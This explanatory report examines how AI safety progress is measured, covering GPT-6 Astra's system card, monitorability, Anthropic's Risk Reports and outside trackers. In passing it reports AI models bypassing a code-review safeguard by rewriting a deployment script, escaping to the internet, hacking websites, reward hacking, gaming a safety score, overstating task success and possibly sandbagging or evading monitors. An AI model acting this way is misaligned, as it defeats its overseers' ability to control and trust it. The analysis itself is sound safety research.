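In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, search near them for prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Three steps with a probability of one in ten each, followed by one with a probability of one in five, give a total of one in 5,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But the prompts were artificial, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

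### Can near misses stand in for disasters?

A near miss is a failure that stops short of serious harm, and a precursor is an event that tends to come before a worse one. Both are more common than disasters, so changes in them are easier to measure. In OpenAI's replay, the number of tasks with milder flags fell from about 10,600 with Sol to about 7,400 with Astra. If the tasks are independent, the data support a fall of 28% to 32%, a much narrower range than for severe flags. For models already in use, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a precursor, which would show how close a model is to a failure that hasn't happened yet.

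The main objection to tracking a precursor is that it may not rise and fall with the outcome it stands for. Between Sol and Astra, milder flags fell by 30% and severe flags by 53%, while flags for searching for credentials rose. Someone who tracked only credential searches would have concluded that Astra was the more dangerous model.

For a disaster that always begins with a particular precursor,

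chance of disaster = chance of precursor × chance that the precursor leads to disaster.

When a precursor becomes less frequent, the risk falls in proportion only if the chance that the precursor leads to harm stays the same, and that chance may be higher for a more capable model. If a new model searched for credentials half as often but was three times as likely to misuse the ones it found, misuse would rise by 50%.

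Precursors are more convincing when the harm cannot happen without them. In one of Astra's severe cases described by OpenAI, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code into a live product, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. Attempts to get around controls and overstatements of how well a task went both draw mild flags, but only the attempts are a step towards this kind of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face had a precursor of the first kind, since OpenAI's agents had already escaped to the internet in May.

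Training a model to lower a precursor can also spoil the precursor as a measure because, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn, the model may lower its risk score without becoming safer. In one of their experiments, the model had to keep a password secret, and the score covered only the first token of each reply. The model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model before and after training. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and after training it never did. They could rule out this way of gaming the score because they had kept a second measure out of training.

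## Can overall risk rise while safety scores improve?

A safety score can improve while expected harm grows, because the score covers only one of the factors that produce harm. Suppose attackers try to misuse a model 1,000 times in a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage. The 40 successes do $400,000 of damage. With the next model, only 1% of attempts succeed, a fourfold improvement. But that model is also more capable, so attackers try 3,000 times and each success does $20,000 of damage. They succeed only 30 times, but the damage comes to $600,000.

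The change in expected harm is the product of the three changes:

¼ × 3 × 2 = 1.5

Expected harm rises by half even though the failure rate and the number of successful attacks both fall. To keep expected harm constant, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to one sixth of its original value.

These numbers are invented, but the factors can easily rise together. A more capable model attracts more users, including criminals, and that growth alone can outweigh a lower failure rate. Capability can also reduce the damage, for instance if defenders use the model to repair software flaws before attackers find them. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily more dangerous, but a lower failure rate isn't enough to show that it is safer.

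### Why GPT-6 Astra's results conflict

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra resisted attacks and respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra's system card includes results on each of these points. Some came from the outside testers SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models.

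| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests refused (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |
| Hacking challenges solved on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Break-ins to software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Reverse-engineering tasks solved within four tries (OpenAI) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
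| Evidence of misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning (OpenAI) | More | Less |

SecureBio's results qualify OpenAI's claim that Astra handles both harmful and harmless requests better. In biology, Astra refused nearly 5% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol, so its safety improvement there came partly from being more cautious.

The hacking results matter more for overall risk. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget could buy about three times as many successes. But Astra is harder to jailbreak. When OpenAI tried a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks without its product filters, they worked 41% of the time on Sol and 8.5% of the time on Astra, a nearly fivefold fall. Together, the two changes would mean about 38% less harm if each success did the same damage with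 either model. Harm would rise if each success with Astra did more than about 1.6 times as much damage.

This calculation is crude. The jailbreaks were aimed at earlier models, which makes Astra look safer, and the calculation ignores the filters and access limits on the finished product. Nobody has measured the damage per success, but a 60% rise is plausible because Astra can break into targets that Sol couldn't. The published figures therefore don't show whether the risk of cyber misuse went up or down.

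### What does it mean to cross a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help.

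A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its decision partly on trials in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no hints. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code outside a widely used browser's sandbox. That version of the browser lacked some security protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it found a flaw in an operating system and used it to gain greater privileges within 12 hours. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of tests differed in their targets and methods. OpenAI had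 to judge whether the successes in its own trials amounted to "many" critical systems, and it chose the more cautious classification.

A model can also become considerably more capable without reaching the threshold that triggers new safeguards. In one biology test, models predict how mutations change a protein's function, and perfect predictions score 1. Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, a third higher, but both were below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary.

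Safety training can hide a model's dangerous abilities from tests by making it refuse to answer. On questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63% against an expert baseline of 80%. But it refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably in between, and OpenAI uses the higher one as a precaution. In its tests for Critical biological ability, OpenAI also uses a version of the model without the usual refusals.

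Crossing a threshold obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, but the threshold doesn't measure the risk that remains with them in place. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. This was a judgement about the remaining risk, made without a published limit on how much was acceptable.

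### Was it reasonable to release a model that is harder to monitor?

Monitorability is how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehaviour. Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed.

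OpenAI argues that a model's own good behaviour is the main protection against this kind of harm, and that monitoring is an additional layer. Astra broke rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. The worst monitoring results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning generally do much better, and many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning.

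OpenAI also added protections for the launch. A monitor can pause or end a customer's conversation with Astra if it detects severe misbehaviour. Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity and found none, even though OpenAI let them see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance.

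Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI lost ground with GPT-6.2 despite similar safety scores. The expected-harm formula supports this view if the newer model can do more damage. If each failure does twice as much damage, the failure rate must halve to keep the risk constant, so an unchanged score means the risk has doubled.

Astra's scores improved, so this argument applies to it only if the improvement was too small or partly illusory. The decline in monitorability makes a partly illusory improvement a more serious possibility, because OpenAI's case for release relies in part on the replayed coding tasks, where the monitor depends on the chain of thought. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour only about 47% as often as it caught Sol's, that would explain the entire fall in severe flags on those tasks. OpenAI measured monitorability on different tasks, so we can't tell from those results how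 much detection fell in the replay.

Some of the evidence doesn't have this weakness. In the simulated office work, testers can see whether a payment went out or a file leaked without reading the model's reasoning, and Astra did better there too. Astra therefore probably does behave better in ordinary work. The evidence is much weaker for rare, deliberate misbehaviour, which a model would have most reason to hide. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming in a test. This is also a problem for capability thresholds, since a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the model was trying.

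OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI doesn't specify the limit in the system card, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

### Do safety tests just reward capable models?

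A safety score can also rise without any work on safety, because the model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues studied this in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of language models, they combined the scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

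The correlation between general capability and safety score was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was much weaker for resistance to jailbreaks and for some tests of social bias. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" to describe presenting general capability gains as safety progress. They recommended that safety researchers focus on tests where greater capability alone does not improve scores.

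In a 2025 comparison, the UK AI Security Institute found little relation between AI models' capability and their robustness to attack. It measured capability with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and robustness with attacks from a public competition against AI agents. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A correlation of 0.8 would have accounted for 64%.

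The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. TruthfulQA partly tests knowledge, since a model needs knowledge to avoid common misconceptions. Resisting an attack depends more on what the developer trained the model to refuse, and a more capable model may understand an attacker's disguised request better. The institute concludes that a system's robustness depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into building and testing defences. Its comparison probably also covered a narrower range of models than the 2024 study, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation.

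Results from the GPT-6 family in 2026 support the institute's explanation. OpenAI tested two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on the same fixed jailbreaks as Astra. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
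| Cyber | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

Luna refused about seven times as many of the severe biology prompts as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High biological ability, so greater biological capability can't explain its advantage. Luna also beat the more capable GPT-6 Sol on cyber prompts. Astra did best in every row, but the results don't show whether this was because it is more capable or because OpenAI trained it more thoroughly. The prompts favour all the GPT-6 models over GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

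Other tests in the same system card still mix safety with capability. HealthBench Professional grades both the quality and the safety of answers to clinicians, and Astra scored 64.7 to Sol's 60.5. Better medical answers protect patients, but we can't tell from a single score whether Astra became more careful or just learned more medicine. A model that knows more medicine isn't necessarily harder to misuse.

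### How can every release add little while the total grows?

Developers can also judge a model by its marginal risk, which depends on what they assume people would use without it. If the alternative is a rival's model, the baseline risk rises every time that model becomes more capable.

Suppose several companies take turns releasing models, and each new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project by 10% relative to the best model already available. If the chance starts at 1%, the first release raises it to 1.1%, and the company can truthfully say that it has added little. After 20 such releases, the chance is 6.7%, nearly seven times what it was at the start, even though no single release looked alarming.

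Measuring against a fixed baseline shows the total increase in risk, including what earlier models added. The UK AI Security Institute's study of virus-recovery protocols used people with only the internet as its baseline. If the comparison group had used the previous year's best model, the measured effect of the same new model might have been much smaller.

Companies defend comparisons with rivals by arguing that a developer controls only its own contribution to risk. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, withholding one more model does little to stop attackers and deprives honest users of that model. Withholding it may even increase the risk if customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. This argument is reasonable for a single release, provided that the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain.

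Several companies have written some version of the idea into their safety policies:

- OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
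- The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, because its own addition to the risk would be small.
- Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model that only matched its rivals would not do.

OpenAI's threat models for Astra also consider "counterfactual uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The term doesn't specify whether the model is compared with a textbook, a search engine or another company's model, and the choice could change the result completely.

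The main weakness of the defence is that every company can use it at once. Each treats the others' models as given, so none takes responsibility for the total risk. A company's own releases also partly determine the baseline, because they put pressure on rivals to respond and can show them what is possible. A company that helped raise the baseline can't fairly blame it on others later. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore valuable, but each of a series of small adjustments could meet it.

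Publishing both comparisons would avoid much of the problem. Comparing a model's risk with that of rivals' current models helps a company decide whether withholding its own would achieve anything. Comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as the risk from the internet without AI, shows a government how much protection society needs.

### Where do blocked attackers go?

Displacement occurs when attackers who fail against one system turn to another. The first system's safeguard therefore prevents less harm, but its test scores stay the same.

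Suppose a new filter stops 100 attackers who would otherwise have succeeded. Twenty give up, and 80 switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them. If harm is proportional to usefulness, those 80 do as much harm as 40 would have done with the original model, so the filter prevents 60% of the harm. If the open-weight model catches up a year later, the filter still blocks every attack but prevents only 20% of the harm.

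How quickly this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute cites a gap of four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from an index of popular benchmarks, and the eight-month figure from METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete. The institute suggests that the estimates may differ because developers of open models concentrate on popular benchmarks, or because their models struggle more with long tasks. The longer estimate is probably more relevant to an attacker who wants an agent to run a long hacking operation, and the shorter one to somebody who only needs questions answered.

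The same institute notes that the cost of developing a model with any given ability has fallen quickly. As more developers can afford to build such a model, it becomes harder to ensure that they all safeguard theirs. A safeguard on the most capable model is therefore most useful just after release, when attackers have no equally good substitute.

Attackers can also switch between one company's products. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models, while Astra received stronger ones. GPT-6 Sol is easier to jailbreak than Astra, so an attacker who doesn't need Astra's full ability has little reason to attack it. Giving the two cheaper models weaker safeguards may still be a sensible trade-off, because OpenAI rates both of them High, not Critical, in cybersecurity.

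Displacement can make a company's figures misleading. If criminals leave a well-protected service for a weaker one, the first company will record less misuse even if the number of victims stays the same. To find out whether harm has fallen, investigators would need data from several companies and information about open-weight models that people run on their own computers, where no company can monitor their use.

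The argument is weaker for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. If an agent deletes a customer's files while doing ordinary work, there is no attacker who would otherwise have found another way to delete them. Preventing the mistake therefore prevents the harm, unless the customer would have switched to another company's agent that makes the same mistake. Improving Astra's behaviour could reduce harm even if its stronger jailbreak defences only sent attackers elsewhere.

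## How is overall progress judged, and who checks it?

No formula combines a lower jailbreak rate, a more dangerous ability and a less readable chain of thought into one number, so somebody has to weigh them against each other, usually the company that built the model. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. These are policies that describe which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond.

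Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Under the new version, it regularly publishes a judgment of its overall risk and the argument behind it, which outsiders can check.

### What does Anthropic promise?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July drops that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

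GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair point, but the old commitment gave outsiders a fixed standard to hold Anthropic to. Without it, they depend more on Anthropic's own account of how much risk remains.

Anthropic gives that account in Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Each covers all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must describe what its models can do, what protections it has, and how much absolute risk remains. It must also assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If it defends a decision mainly on marginal risk, it must compare itself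 with its competitors and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes to its protections since the previous report, including temporary lapses. This helps readers judge progress because they can find out whether the safeguards described six months earlier were in use. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August, so the third is due by mid-February 2027.

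### How do many results become one verdict?

The August report is 186 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument about misalignment claim by claim. Anthropic first lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, hiding back doors in code or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the risk into misbehaviour it already knows about, unknown misbehaviour that occurs across many situations, and unknown misbehaviour that occurs only in particular ones. For each part,

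expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that goes unprevented.

Test results are evidence about these factors. For example, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests supports a low value for the first factor, and a monitor that catches most bad actions supports a low value for the third.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so they aren't independent layers of protection. If there were a 10% chance that the claim is false, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk would be at least 0.1%, however strong the rest of the argument is.

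Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he is sceptical of the evidence because a model with covert capabilities might also recognise the tests. He also doubts that the eight pathways are enough, because Anthropic designed its arguments around them and they may not represent a danger that nobody expected. He points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, which is a serious problem for an argument that relies on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave.

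### Why did "very low" become "low"?

Anthropic states its conclusions about misalignment risk in words, and by its own account the risk rose at least twice while the label stayed at "very low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

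Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argued that its detailed claims supported "very low" for the pathways it had studied, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He also notes that Anthropic rated one component of the total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the overall rating can't be lower than that.

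The August rating covered Anthropic's models as a group, while the rating for Claude Opus 5 covered only that model. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, three weeks before the August report. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic had rated Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. The Opus 5 rating therefore relied on a comparison with Fable 5. The August rating described the situation on 15 July, before Opus 5 came out, and included Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

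Anthropic used the same words for different things in the two places, and the company-wide rating had already changed when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The "very low" for Opus 5 and a later "low" therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous. In AISI's supply-chain test, Opus 5 attacked outsiders in 1% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did, so the little direct evidence weakly suggests that Opus 5.5 is less dangerous.

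Anthropic's February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons is another rating that changed after the fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic revised the verdict when it discovered the gap. Comparisons of the February and August reports should use the corrected verdict, because the original would suggest that the protections got worse between the two reports, when Anthropic had in fact repaired them.

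### Words or numbers?

Words such as "very low" and "low" rank risks but don't show how far apart they are. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and "low" meant a chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 11,000 would multiply the risk by about 90 but leave the label at "very low". A further rise to 1 in 9,000 would change the label to "low", although the risk had grown by less than a quarter.

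These boundaries are invented, because Anthropic's policy doesn't set a numerical scale for the verdicts in its Risk Reports. Readers also can't average the ratings for different threats or count a move between labels as a fixed amount of progress. But words don't imply precision that nobody has, and Anthropic does record changes within a label by noting that a risk is "higher than" before.

A numerical risk model puts estimates into a formula like Anthropic's and multiplies them across the steps of a scenario. Announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But in August it mostly filled in its own formula with words that can't be multiplied, such as "very unlikely" for the chance of some kinds of misalignment and "somewhat likely" for the chance of preventing the resulting harm.

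With numbers, the calculation would be possible but very uncertain. Suppose an analyst gives a scenario a 1% chance per year, estimates the damage at $10 billion, and expects 10% of that damage to remain after safeguards. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could be off by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, in either direction, which gives a range of about $185,000 to $540 million a year.

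A figure this vague can't show that the risk is acceptable, but it may still help measure change. If a new safeguard halves the unprevented share and nothing else changes, expected harm also halves, whatever the other two factors are. The analyst then needs good evidence only about the safeguard. This method works better for comparing safeguards on one model than for comparing model generations, because a new model usually changes the other factors too.

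### How does Anthropic grade its own plans?

Alongside the Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company doesn't treat the goals as binding commitments, but it has promised to grade its progress in public. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of old goals, so readers can check whether the company changed a goal after setting it.

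| Goal | Target date | Outcome, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Study what research would cost under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
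| Find jailbreaks better than bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest test. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with participants in its bounty programmes on biological weapons, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

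This shows that Anthropic has become better at attacking its own safeguards, but not that the safeguards have become safer. The comparison also left out chemical weapons, which were part of the original goal. Still, the system could make later measurements of progress more reliable, because an automated attacker can apply the same effort to an old classifier and a new one, whereas human attackers change from one bounty programme to the next.

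Anthropic did less well on alignment. It kept an up-to-date public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and reported alignment tests for its models. But it tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed.

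Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and hasn't replaced it. It may be sensible to stop a check that finds nothing, but the October roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas for which the policy promises concrete plans. The roadmap has only a continuing promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic says it is still considering which goals work best for alignment.

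Most of the other goals also describe work that Anthropic will do, such as building a prototype or writing a report. Anthropic could achieve all of them without measurably reducing risk. They are still useful because outsiders can verify a missed deadline much more easily than a claim about the chance of catastrophe.

### Who checks the verdict?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic both makes the argument for its safety and judges whether the argument is good enough. Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report. Anthropic also pays for an outside review about once a year, but the review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

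The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, although its board or the Trust can also declare a report significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at any time, but it had not requested one for the August report.

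When an outside review did take place, it found serious problems. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees when it concluded in the February report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about 17% of similar employees could have disagreed (a 95% bound). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

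METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict, and still thought so after seeing Anthropic's planned revisions. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

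METR's review was useful because it assessed the verdict separately from the argument for it. Readers would have had no reason to doubt the evidence if they had seen only the "very low" verdict, but METR's criticisms alone might have made them think the risk was higher. The February evidence was also likely to lose value quickly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that by August, Anthropic was less confident about automated research because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

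Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review, and a company could refuse a critic that access. METR also helps AI companies write their safety policies, so it may later judge a policy it helped write. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and they allow reviewers to publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

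### What can independent trackers show?

Trackers and indices run by outsiders compare many companies at once. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's newly launched Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including prompt injection, manipulative design and ideological bias. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

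The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, but the order at the top is less certain. The test has 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. Google DeepMind had the worst model for reward hacking, but a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best for prompt injection. This is a reason to be wary of ranking companies on a single benchmark.

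The tracker can't yet show change over time, because its first results are only a baseline. If Gray Swan keeps the old models available and runs them on each new version of a benchmark, it could produce the consistent series of results that company system cards lack.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions, but it works with some of the companies it ranks. It worked with OpenAI to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model still came last for prompt injection, so that partnership evidently did not secure a good result. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the evaluations, though they don't show that the results are biased.

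MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models partly by comparing them with other models. Its AILuminate test gives the top grade to a model that breaks the test's rules in fewer than 0.1% of answers. The four lower grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system based on small open models. A model with less than half as many violations as the reference gets "Very Good", and one with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many gets "Good".

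A model's grade can therefore change even when the model hasn't. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 4% of answers and a model does so in 1.6%. The model has 0.4 times as many violations and gets "Very Good". If MLCommons adopted a better reference with a rate of 2%, the same model would have 0.8 times as many and drop to "Good". Buyers can use relative grades to compare a model with what is available, but they would need the violation rates to follow progress over several years.

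The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies, not models. Staff collect evidence on a set of indicators, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The July 2026 edition includes a section on each company's progress. Such an index can cover things that model tests don't measure, such as whether a company has a plan for serious incidents. But a company can improve its grade by publishing a better policy without changing its models, and grades may shift because the panel or the indicators have changed. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI and called for a pause in 2023, so its choice of indicators probably reflects its concerns.

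METR has proposed something closer to a measure of total risk. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI, first for each company as a whole and then for the industry, and to track models' unintended behaviour systematically over time. An industry-wide assessment could reveal a rise in risk that companies miss when they compare themselves with their rivals. But METR needs the companies' cooperation and relies on donations. It was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main programmes in 2026.

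### What should an organisation that only uses AI measure?

Most organisations buy AI systems and don't need to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe. An insurer that uses a model to draft letters, for example, can measure how often the drafts contain serious errors. This is called a key risk indicator, and it works best if managers decide in advance at what level they will act. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away a bad month.

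Suppose the insurer's staff check 400 random drafts a month and normally find serious errors in 1%, or four drafts. The managers decide to suspend the system and investigate if the staff find nine or more. If the true error rate stayed the same, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled, the staff would reach the limit about 40% of the time in a given month and about 80% of the time within three months. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms, so the right choice depends on how much harm a bad letter can do.

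The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, set objectives that it can measure where practicable, check its results, and continually improve its AI management system. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this.

The certificate covers how an organisation manages risk, not how much risk is left. Two insurers with error rates of 1% and 5% could both be certified if they follow the required process. Continual improvement can also mean better records or training, so a customer who wants to know whether errors have fallen would need to ask for the current and past error rates.

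### Do laws require comparable figures?

GovAI notes that company frameworks have formed a foundation for new laws. These laws share some of the frameworks' weaknesses. They require companies to assess risk and report serious incidents, but mostly let the companies choose the measurements.

| Rules | Updated risk assessments | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, used to show compliance with the AI Act) | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
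| California's SB 53 | A report with each new frontier model, and regular summaries of the risk from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No compulsory audit, but companies must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
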